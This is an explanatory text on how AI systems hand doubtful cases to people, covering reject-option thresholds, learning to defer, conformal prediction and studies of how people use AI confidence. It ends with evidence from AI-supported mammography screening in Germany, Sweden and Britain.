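*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, as C's are. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which would help a machine that is overconfident about cancers but not about healthy scans.

### Why a person's average accuracy misleads

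The 80% in the example might be the person's average over all the clinic's scans. Suppose she gets 58 of the 60 easy scans right but only 22 of the 40 hard ones. Her average is still 80%, but she is right on only 55% of the hard scans, which are the ones A refers. Her 18 errors on them bring the total to 21 and the cost to 2,300, which is higher than the cost with no handoff.

With her real accuracy in the formula, the threshold is 0.50 for hard scans and about 0.92 for easy ones. A's confidence is above the threshold in both groups, so A should keep all the scans. The value of h must be the person's accuracy on cases like the one being decided, which a clinic can measure only by recording how people do on different kinds of cases.

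A recent test shows the same effect when a second AI model takes the person's place. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model that was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions could hand some of them over to Gemma 4 31B, which was right on 87.5%. Handing over the 10% it was least confident about gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Handing over half reduced the combined accuracy to 87.7%. Gemma could have corrected only 37 of the first model's answers, and it was wrong on 100 questions that the first model got right.

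Average error rates can also make a handoff look pointless when it would help. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors were less likely to be wrong than an algorithm on about 5% of the images, even though their overall error rate was higher, at about 5.5% compared with about 4%.

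The researchers trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict where doctors would disagree, as a stand-in for the doctors' errors. They then gave doctors the images where these predictions most favoured the doctors over the algorithm, and the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Some of this gain came from having more doctors look at each remaining image, since the algorithm had freed up their time. The gains were much larger when the researchers sorted the images by the actual error rates, which nobody would know in practice. Better predictions of who will be wrong could therefore help more than a slightly better algorithm.

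### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the machine keeps, and risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw a risk–coverage curve, testers sort the cases by confidence and calculate the risk as the machine keeps more of them, starting with the most confident. A's risk is 5% up to 60% coverage and then climbs to 19% at full coverage. C's curve is identical, and B's is flat at 19%. Cacioli compared four language models at 50% coverage, which is one point on each model's curve.

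The first referrals usually remove the most errors. Referring ten of A's hard scans removes four machine errors on average, while referring ten of its easy scans removes only half an error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's exact version of this result, which is that under the best rule, errors fall as referrals increase at a rate equal to the threshold. If a machine refers every case with more than a 25% chance of error, referring the last of those cases removes a quarter of an error on average.

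Some machines can handle a large share of cases themselves at almost no risk. Raghu's algorithm made no errors on the 35% of images where its output was most decisive. Using the two trained networks to choose the images raised this share to 44%.

Even so, a model with an impressive curve can fail to refer most of its errors. The wildlife study *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used a model to decide whether camera-trap photographs contained animals. The model referred about 1% of them, so people would have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and only 57.7% of those it referred, so it was good at picking out doubtful images. But it kept nearly all of the roughly 150,000 test images. By these figures, it made about 3,300 errors on the images it kept and 550 on those it referred, so people would have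 seen only about one in seven of its errors.

A risk–coverage curve also leaves out what happens to the referred cases, as *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out. The next table adds the person's errors to machine A's, for a person who does equally well on all scans and for one who struggles with the hard ones:

| Coverage | Risk on kept scans | Total errors: person right on 80% of easy and hard scans | Total errors: person right on 97% of easy and 55% of hard scans |
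|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 19 | 19 |
| 60% | 5% | 11 | 21 |
| 0% | – | 20 | 20 |

The machine's risk at 60% coverage looks equally good in both clinics, but the handoff works in only one of them.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training the referral rule on the person's errors as well as the machine's. Each training case needs an input, the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag gave a network one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary answers, and trained it to minimise

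loss = −log P(right answer) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. The network always gains by putting probability on the right answer, and it also gains by putting probability on "defer" when the person was right. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the two goals compete.

Suppose 60% of scans of a certain kind show cancer, and the person reads 80% of all scans of that kind correctly. With enough data, the network's probabilities approach 0.60/1.80 = 33% for "cancer", 0.40/1.80 = 22% for "healthy" and 0.80/1.80 = 44% for "defer". "Defer" is the highest, so the network refers the scan. If the person were right on only 55% of such scans, the probabilities would be 39%, 26% and 35%, and the network would answer "cancer". Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best solution compares, for each case, the probability of the most likely diagnosis with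 the probability that the person is right. Engineers can add a penalty for each referral.

The method can also account for information only the person has, such as a patient's history. The network isn't given the history, but it can learn which kinds of scans the person reads well.

Training the answers and the referral rule together lets the machine specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the person handles one group of cases perfectly, and the machine is too simple to fit both groups. It does badly on both if it is trained to fit both, but it can do well on the second group if it leaves the first to the person.

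Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that letting a machine neglect hard cases in training is unsuitable for real workplaces, because it will do badly on those cases when the experts are away. They train the machine on all cases and model the experts separately, which seems safer wherever staffing varies. Their method also needs less data, because it requires only one expert's answer to each training case, whereas earlier methods for teams required every expert's answer.

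### Limits on how many cases people can take

A threshold may refer more cases than people have time for. If the clinic in the first example can take only 20 of A's 40 hard scans, the cost falls to 1,600 instead of 1,300. When cases differ, the clinic should first refer those with the largest expected saving:

saving = (h − p)L − c

The cases most worth handing over aren't always the ones on which the machine is least confident. If the machine has a 40% chance of reading a scan correctly and the person has a 45% chance, referring it saves nothing, because the referral costs as much as the extra accuracy is worth. Referring a scan saves 25 when the machine has a 60% chance and the person has a 90% chance.

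When several experts share the work, the best choice for one case depends on how the other cases are assigned. If one expert were better than everyone else at everything, a rule without limits would send that expert every case. Alves and colleagues limit how many cases each expert can receive, then use a program to find the assignment that minimizes the cost of errors across a whole batch. The limits can change from day to day without retraining. On fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

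Each referral can also tire the person who takes it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If a person's accuracy also fell from 78% to 66% and c/L stayed at 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.61. By the end, the hard scans, which A has a 60% chance of getting right, would only just qualify for referral.

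Their system counts how many cases the person has already taken and learns when to use the person's remaining attention. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than the best of four other methods by about 1 to 3 percentage points, averaged over all levels of coverage. The tests used simulated people and treated every case as equally tiring. When the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, sharing the work did no better than using either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

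Fatigue doesn't always follow a smooth curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. The paper's system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session, and adjusts when it finds out whether the person got earlier referrals right. In tests on real answers from three people who had labelled everyday images, it was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance.

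Most of the improvement came from the usual pattern. In simulations, withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether the person is right only from the cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered. Sending her an occasional case would solve this. They also warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor staff.

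### Conformal prediction

All these rules need an estimate of p. Conformal prediction replaces it with a guarantee about a set of answers. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and the machine produces a set that contains the right answer at least 1 − ε of the time. If the set holds one answer, the machine acts on it. If it holds several, the machine hands over. Here are the steps for machine A with an ε of 10%:

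1. Collect N cases with known answers that the machine didn't train on. Here they are the 100 scans.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the machine gave to the right answer. If A was 95% confident and right, the score is 0.05. If it was 95% confident and wrong, the right answer had a probability of 5% and the score is 0.95. A has 57 scores of 0.05, 24 of 0.40, 16 of 0.60 and 3 of 0.95.
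3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so A's cut-off score, q, is the 91st, which is 0.60.
4. For each new scan, include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q, or 0.40.

On an easy scan, A gives one answer 95% and the other 5%, so the set holds one answer and A keeps the scan. On a hard scan, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so the set holds both answers and A refers the scan. C's cut-off score is 0.95, so its set includes every answer with a probability of at least 5%. C therefore refers the same 40 scans as A, even though it reports 95% confidence on them, so the procedure has corrected its overconfidence. B has to include both answers every time, so it refers all 100 scans. The guarantee still holds when the confidence signal is poor, but more scans are referred.

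The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st old score is at least 91/101, or just over 90%. A distribution shift, such as one caused by a new scanner, breaks this assumption.

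Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all cases. Suppose the machine produces 50 sets with one answer and 50 with several, and 10 of the 100 sets lack the right answer. If all 10 are single-answer sets, the machine is wrong on 20% of the cases it keeps, although ε is 10%.

The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the method works badly. Suppose 10% of patients have dense breast tissue, which makes scans harder to read. If their sets contain the right answer 72% of the time and other patients' sets contain it 92% of the time, the average is 90%. Engineers can calibrate each group separately to give each its own guarantee, but they need to know which groups matter and have enough labelled cases from each.

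### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software reads the token probability of each letter. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to determine which actions are still plausible. The robot carries out the action if only one is left, but if both bowls are still plausible, it asks the person which one to use.

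An unlucky set of calibration examples could make the cut-off too lenient, so the researchers aimed for a higher success rate than they needed. With 400 examples, they must aim for about 89% to be 99% sure that the robot will choose the right action at least 85% of the time.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level. They tuned the simpler method to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did in simulation, so that the main difference would be how often each robot asked for help. The first experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and the second an arm that sorted toy food in several steps:

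| Experiment | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |
| Sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan with fewer questions than the simpler method. It still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting experiment. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out.

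In the sorting task, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one calibration example and scored it by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, so small error rates don't add up over many steps. But engineers need a collection of complete tasks with the right action marked at every step.

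The language models in these experiments are long out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model the robot uses. The researchers also replaced their main model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

The guarantee holds only if the person chooses correctly whenever the right action is among the options. The experiments assumed that people always do. If the kitchen robot's helper chose wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, and the robot would miss its target.

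## What people do with a machine's reported confidence

The KnowNo experiments assumed that people always choose correctly when a robot asks for help. In practice, people sometimes accept wrong advice from a machine and sometimes reject right advice. Extra information about the advice can make people more willing to accept advice in general, so that they reject less right advice but accept more wrong advice. It can instead help them tell right advice from wrong, which can reduce both mistakes. In signal detection theory, the first effect is a shift in a person's criterion and the second is an increase in their d′.

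Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought it was on the list. They said it was for 87% of the lists that contained it and 64% of those that didn't. This gives a d′ of about 0.77, so they were poor at telling the two kinds of list apart and leaned strongly towards accepting a list.

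The researchers had hoped the question would make physicians more careful. But those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the others 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The question gave them no new information about which lists to doubt.

### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots rarely state a probability unless asked, so people usually have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table compares this internal confidence with the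 estimates of the 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUROC2 of the model's confidence | AUROC2 of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their errors, but little of it reached the people reading their explanations. People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who knew from ordinary use that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on such a test, much as Gigerenzer argued about quizzes. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain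 why people's estimates were so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, regardless of its internal confidence. Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC2 was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

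To estimate the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, the researchers reanalyzed only the trials in which the two happened to match. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the trials came from an existing experiment, participants had no chance to learn that a model's hedges were reliable. With practice, people might make better use of them.

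Although matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

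### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

For someone who can do the task, an adviser's metacognitive sensitivity can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a person has to choose between four possible answers in each of 100 cases, and gets 70% right without help. She can have one of two advisers:

- Adviser X is right in 80 cases and reports 80% confidence every time.
- Adviser Y is right in only 69 cases. It reports 95% confidence in 60 cases and gets 57 of them right. It reports 30% in the other 40 and gets 12 right.

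With X, she should always follow the advice, which gives 80 right answers. With Y, she should follow the advice in the 60 confident cases and use her own judgement in the other 40. If she gets 70% of those right, the total is 57 + 28 = 85.

Y's advantage depends on how well she does in the cases where it is unsure. If she also finds those cases hard and gets only 20 of the 40 right, the total drops to 77 and X is the better adviser. X is also better for someone who can only guess, because that person should follow either adviser every time.

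Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a general formula for the best accuracy that a person and an adviser can reach together. The simplest version assumes that the person's own accuracy, h, is the same in every case:

joint accuracy = a × [1 − Φ(r)] + h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here a is the adviser's accuracy, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The distance d measures metacognitive sensitivity as the gap, in standard deviations, between the adviser's average logit-transformed confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. The person follows the adviser whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than h, so she ignores a share Φ(r) of its right answers and Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones. The formula's first term counts the right answers she accepts,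 and the second counts the questions she gets right by herself.

To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. Each participant did 100 trials with one of five advisers. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group, based on the group's accuracy before advice.

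| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The adviser in the last row was less accurate than the others and slightly less accurate than the people it advised. Yet people did significantly better with its help than with help from any of the first three advisers. Their results also came fairly close to the formula's predictions, so they must have used the confidence reports sensibly.

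The conditions were favourable, though. The adviser's AUROC2 of 0.99 means that its confidence was almost always higher when it was right than when it was wrong, whereas most of the language models described earlier scored between 0.5 and 0.9. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the adviser. Doctors may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

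The effect seems to be smaller with real classifiers. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers combined the answers of 20 image classifiers with those of people who had labelled the same distorted photographs. For each image, a program chose the person's or the classifier's answer, depending on which was more likely to be right at its level of confidence. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that an increase of 0.1 in a classifier's AUROC2 went with an increase of roughly 0.7 percentage points in joint accuracy, and the same increase in a person's AUROC2 went with about 0.6 points.

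Nobody in this study received advice, and people might use confidence less consistently than the program did. The paper also cites Hemmer and colleagues' review of 53 studies. In only 16 of them did people and AI together outperform both the people alone and the AI alone.

### Telling people how reliable the confidence is

Pairs of people can also benefit from sharing their confidence. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people judged which of two brief displays contained a striped patch with higher contrast, and talked it over if they disagreed. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member alone, and a model in which they shared their confidence explained the results well. When one partner was much worse, the pair did worse than its better member. A later study by Pescetelli and colleagues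 found that pairs gained more from working together when their average metacognitive sensitivity was higher.

Lee and colleagues conclude that an AI system should report its metacognitive sensitivity as well as its confidence in the current case. A meta-d′ of 3.2 would mean nothing to most users, so they suggest a thermometer-like scale running from no metacognitive sensitivity to high. They also suggest a five-to-ten-minute demonstration in which users compare an AI whose confidence is informative with one whose confidence isn't.

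They have not tested either format. The closest evidence comes from *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, which gave people seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. In one of its two experiments, participants could read descriptions of these traits. People adapted to their advisers but used the advice less well than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

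### Which numbers to put on the screen

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of displaying an AI's reliability. They asked 272 online participants to judge from census data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Of these four, one group saw only the predictions, one also saw the AI's overall accuracy (80%), one also saw its confidence in each case, and one also saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people. After each case, all participants found out whether they had been right.

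The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence was misleadingly high for four of its eight errors and suitably low for the other four. The table shows roughly how often a typical participant followed each kind of advice, as calculated from the study's regressions.

| What people saw | Average score | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice, AI unsure | Followed wrong advice, AI confident |
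|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Overall accuracy is the same number in every case, like machine B's 81%, so it gives people no reason to trust one prediction more than another. It may have made them follow wrong advice more often, although that increase could be chance. The numbers that varied between cases made people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was unsure. But they also made people more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was confident and wrong.

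Participants made most of their mistakes by accepting wrong advice, which they did in about 6 of the 40 cases in every group that saw the AI's predictions. The improved displays hardly changed this number. They helped mostly by reducing the number of correct predictions that people rejected, from about 2.3 to just over 1. The displays might have reduced both kinds of mistake if the AI had been confident less often when it was wrong.

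*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same experiment to advise on the design of AI systems for physicians. It emphasizes that showing the AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. This is correct, but ordinary confidence scores did slightly better than similar cases, so the original results give no reason to prefer similar cases.

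People who saw information about similar cases were more likely to follow the AI's confident errors than people who saw only its predictions, although Gurney and colleagues describe that information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The group that saw similar cases was slightly less likely to follow these errors than the group that saw confidence scores, but that difference could be chance. The participants weren't physicians, so a hospital should test both formats on its own staff before choosing one.

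In a handoff, the machine keeps the cases in which it is confident, so its confident errors never reach the person. When it passes a case on, the experiment's results support showing its answer with either its confidence or its record on similar cases. But participants who could see that the machine was unsure still followed about half of its wrong predictions.

In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), the best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, so having them check those cases added less than one might expect.

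### People's judgement of their own skill

People deciding whether to accept advice also have to judge how likely they are to be right without it, and many overestimate this. In the fact-checking experiment, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this more to participants' overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

People may also have little idea which of their own answers are wrong. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants' average meta-d′ was barely above zero, at 0.09 when they received guidance from people and 0.13 when it came from AI. Someone whose confidence is this uninformative can't use it to decide when to overrule a machine.

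One possible remedy is to tell people that they are overconfident. Cau and Spano (2025) tested this in *Beyond Awareness*, using the same kind of income task. They classed 91% of the 128 people in their first study as overconfident and fewer than 1% as underconfident. In the second study, 159 people made 20 predictions without AI and received feedback on their answers and calibration. They then made 20 more, either without AI, with AI advice shown after they gave their own answer, or with AI help that depended on how well calibrated they were.

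The feedback alone improved neither accuracy nor calibration in the second set of predictions. Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy, and advice after an initial answer also improved calibration. But Cau and Spano found that these gains came from people agreeing with the AI too readily and copying its confidence, not from weighing its advice. Answering first made people in this study better at accepting correct advice but didn't stop them from following wrong advice, although designers often use this format hoping that people will think more critically about the advice.

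Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Li and others in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they went back to working alone. An overconfident machine might therefore make its users overconfident even when they work without it.

Explanations of how an AI works may do more than feedback to correct overconfidence. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on handoffs in the opposite direction, from people to AI. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment listing prices, and in the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI without seeing its prediction. Beforehand, some saw charts and three examples of how the AI used each piece of information, such as an apartment's features. The others saw no explanation.

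Participants who saw the explanations judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often, and made better choices about which cases to delegate. The explanations did not change how they made their own predictions or how well they understood the AI. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less sure of themselves.

The paper gives the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this mattered little, so she starts to doubt her judgement of new clients and leaves those cases to the AI. This is an improvement if she was bad at judging new clients, but if she was good at it, the explanation has led her to give up cases she should have kept.

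## Handoff in medicine, driving and naval operations

A bad decision in breast screening, on a motorway or aboard a warship can kill people, whereas in the experiments on advice it usually lost someone a few points. Breast screening has by far the most evidence, including studies of several hundred thousand women in working programmes. But radiologists still read every scan in the largest live studies, so the only tests in which software clears women by itself are simulations on old records.

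### Referring doubtful mammograms

German screening, like the Dutch programme, has two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, in which a neural network makes some of these decisions. The network scores each exam from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The software classes exams that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest.

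The researchers simulated this on old exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. In the table, the upper threshold is fixed and the lower one varies.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared | Normal exams cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, software clears fewest | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
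| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, software clears most | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |

The software alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures. In the main setting, the combination did better on both because the software was more accurate than radiologists on the exams it decided.

The comparison is with one radiologist, though, and screening uses two. Screening had found every cancer in the data, so the gain of 2.6 points consists of cancers that one reader missed but the usual process caught. Cancers that both readers missed were not in the data, so the study can't show whether the software would have caught them. Vara, which developed the software, funded the work.

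### What the software decided in live screening

Vara's software then went into use at 12 German screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women there between July 2021 and February 2023, in a study known as PRAIM. They also call the approach decision referral, but in PRAIM the software made no final decisions. It did two things for radiologists who chose to use it:

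- It tagged 57% of exams as normal. Radiologists still read these exams and could recall the woman.
- It marked 1.5% of exams as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such an exam without seeing the mark. If she judged it normal, the software showed an alert, pointed to the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider. She could reject the alert.

For the remaining exams, the software showed no opinion.

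Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000, against 38.3). The alerts probably explain most of the difference. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers. More than half of the overall increase was in DCIS, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that might never have harmed some of the women who had it.

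The software also made confident errors. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams it had tagged as normal, about one in 5,800. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 such exams in the group with the software and 0.23 in the group without it. The numbers are small and exams weren't randomly assigned to the groups, so chance or differences between the groups may explain the gap. The gap could also arise if a "normal" tag made radiologists look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on exams where the software showed no assessment, although the tagged exams were presumably easier.

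Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the software. Some used it to read the exams tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks gave similar results. The closest the study came to a real handoff was a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software.

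Sweden's MASAI trial has since randomised 105,934 women to either standard screening with two radiologists or screening with software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read an exam, but the software never cleared a woman by itself.

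The final results appeared in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, so the rate is a good measure of what screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that the software made screening no worse, and the results showed this. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% drop was not statistically significant. The same paper reports that the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, with 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

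MASAI is strong evidence that a machine's score can safely direct radiologists' attention, at least in one country with one product. It does not show whether the lowest-scoring exams need a radiologist at all. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence to support replacing radiologists.

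Software can also check decisions after people have made them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes live use in Britain, where two or three senior readers reviewed the case again whenever the first readers had cleared a woman whom the software would have recalled. This adds work, but it can catch errors that the first readers had no doubts about.

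### A threshold that went out of date

Thresholds can fail when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of Google's mammography software at two London screening services. The software's results did not affect anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds using data from 2016. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team reset the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

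The software ranked the new exams as well as the old ones, with an area under the curve of 0.98 for both, but its scores were wrong, like those of machine C in the scoring example. New equipment may partly explain this. In the team's older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

The fault was easy to notice because a change in the recall rate shows up within days. If the software had shifted the other way and cleared too many women, the fault would have been much harder to spot. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London deployment, so a few extra misses would not have stood out.

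### Learning when the clinician does better

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn when the clinician does better than the diagnostic software (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). For each case, it needs only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Hospitals can therefore add it to a commercial product without access to the product's internals.

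For each score, CoDoC estimates the benefit and harm of referring exams to clinicians. Suppose the software classifies exams with a score of 0.20 as healthy. In past cases, 1% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy exams scored about 0.20. Clinicians caught 80% of those cancers and raised false alarms on 5% of those healthy exams. Referring these exams would therefore raise the share of cancers found by 0.8 percentage points and lower the share of healthy women cleared by 0.1 points. If a percentage point counts equally in both measures, CoDoC refers the exams.

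Now suppose that only 0.05% of cancers but 30% of healthy exams score about 0.01, and clinicians perform as before. Referral would gain 0.04 points and lose 1.5, so CoDoC leaves these exams to the software. A hospital that cares more about missed cancers can give them more weight.

When past cases include very few cancers, many different thresholds fit them equally well. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. On a small American dataset, this worked better than searching for the best thresholds directly, but the two methods gave nearly the same results on large datasets.

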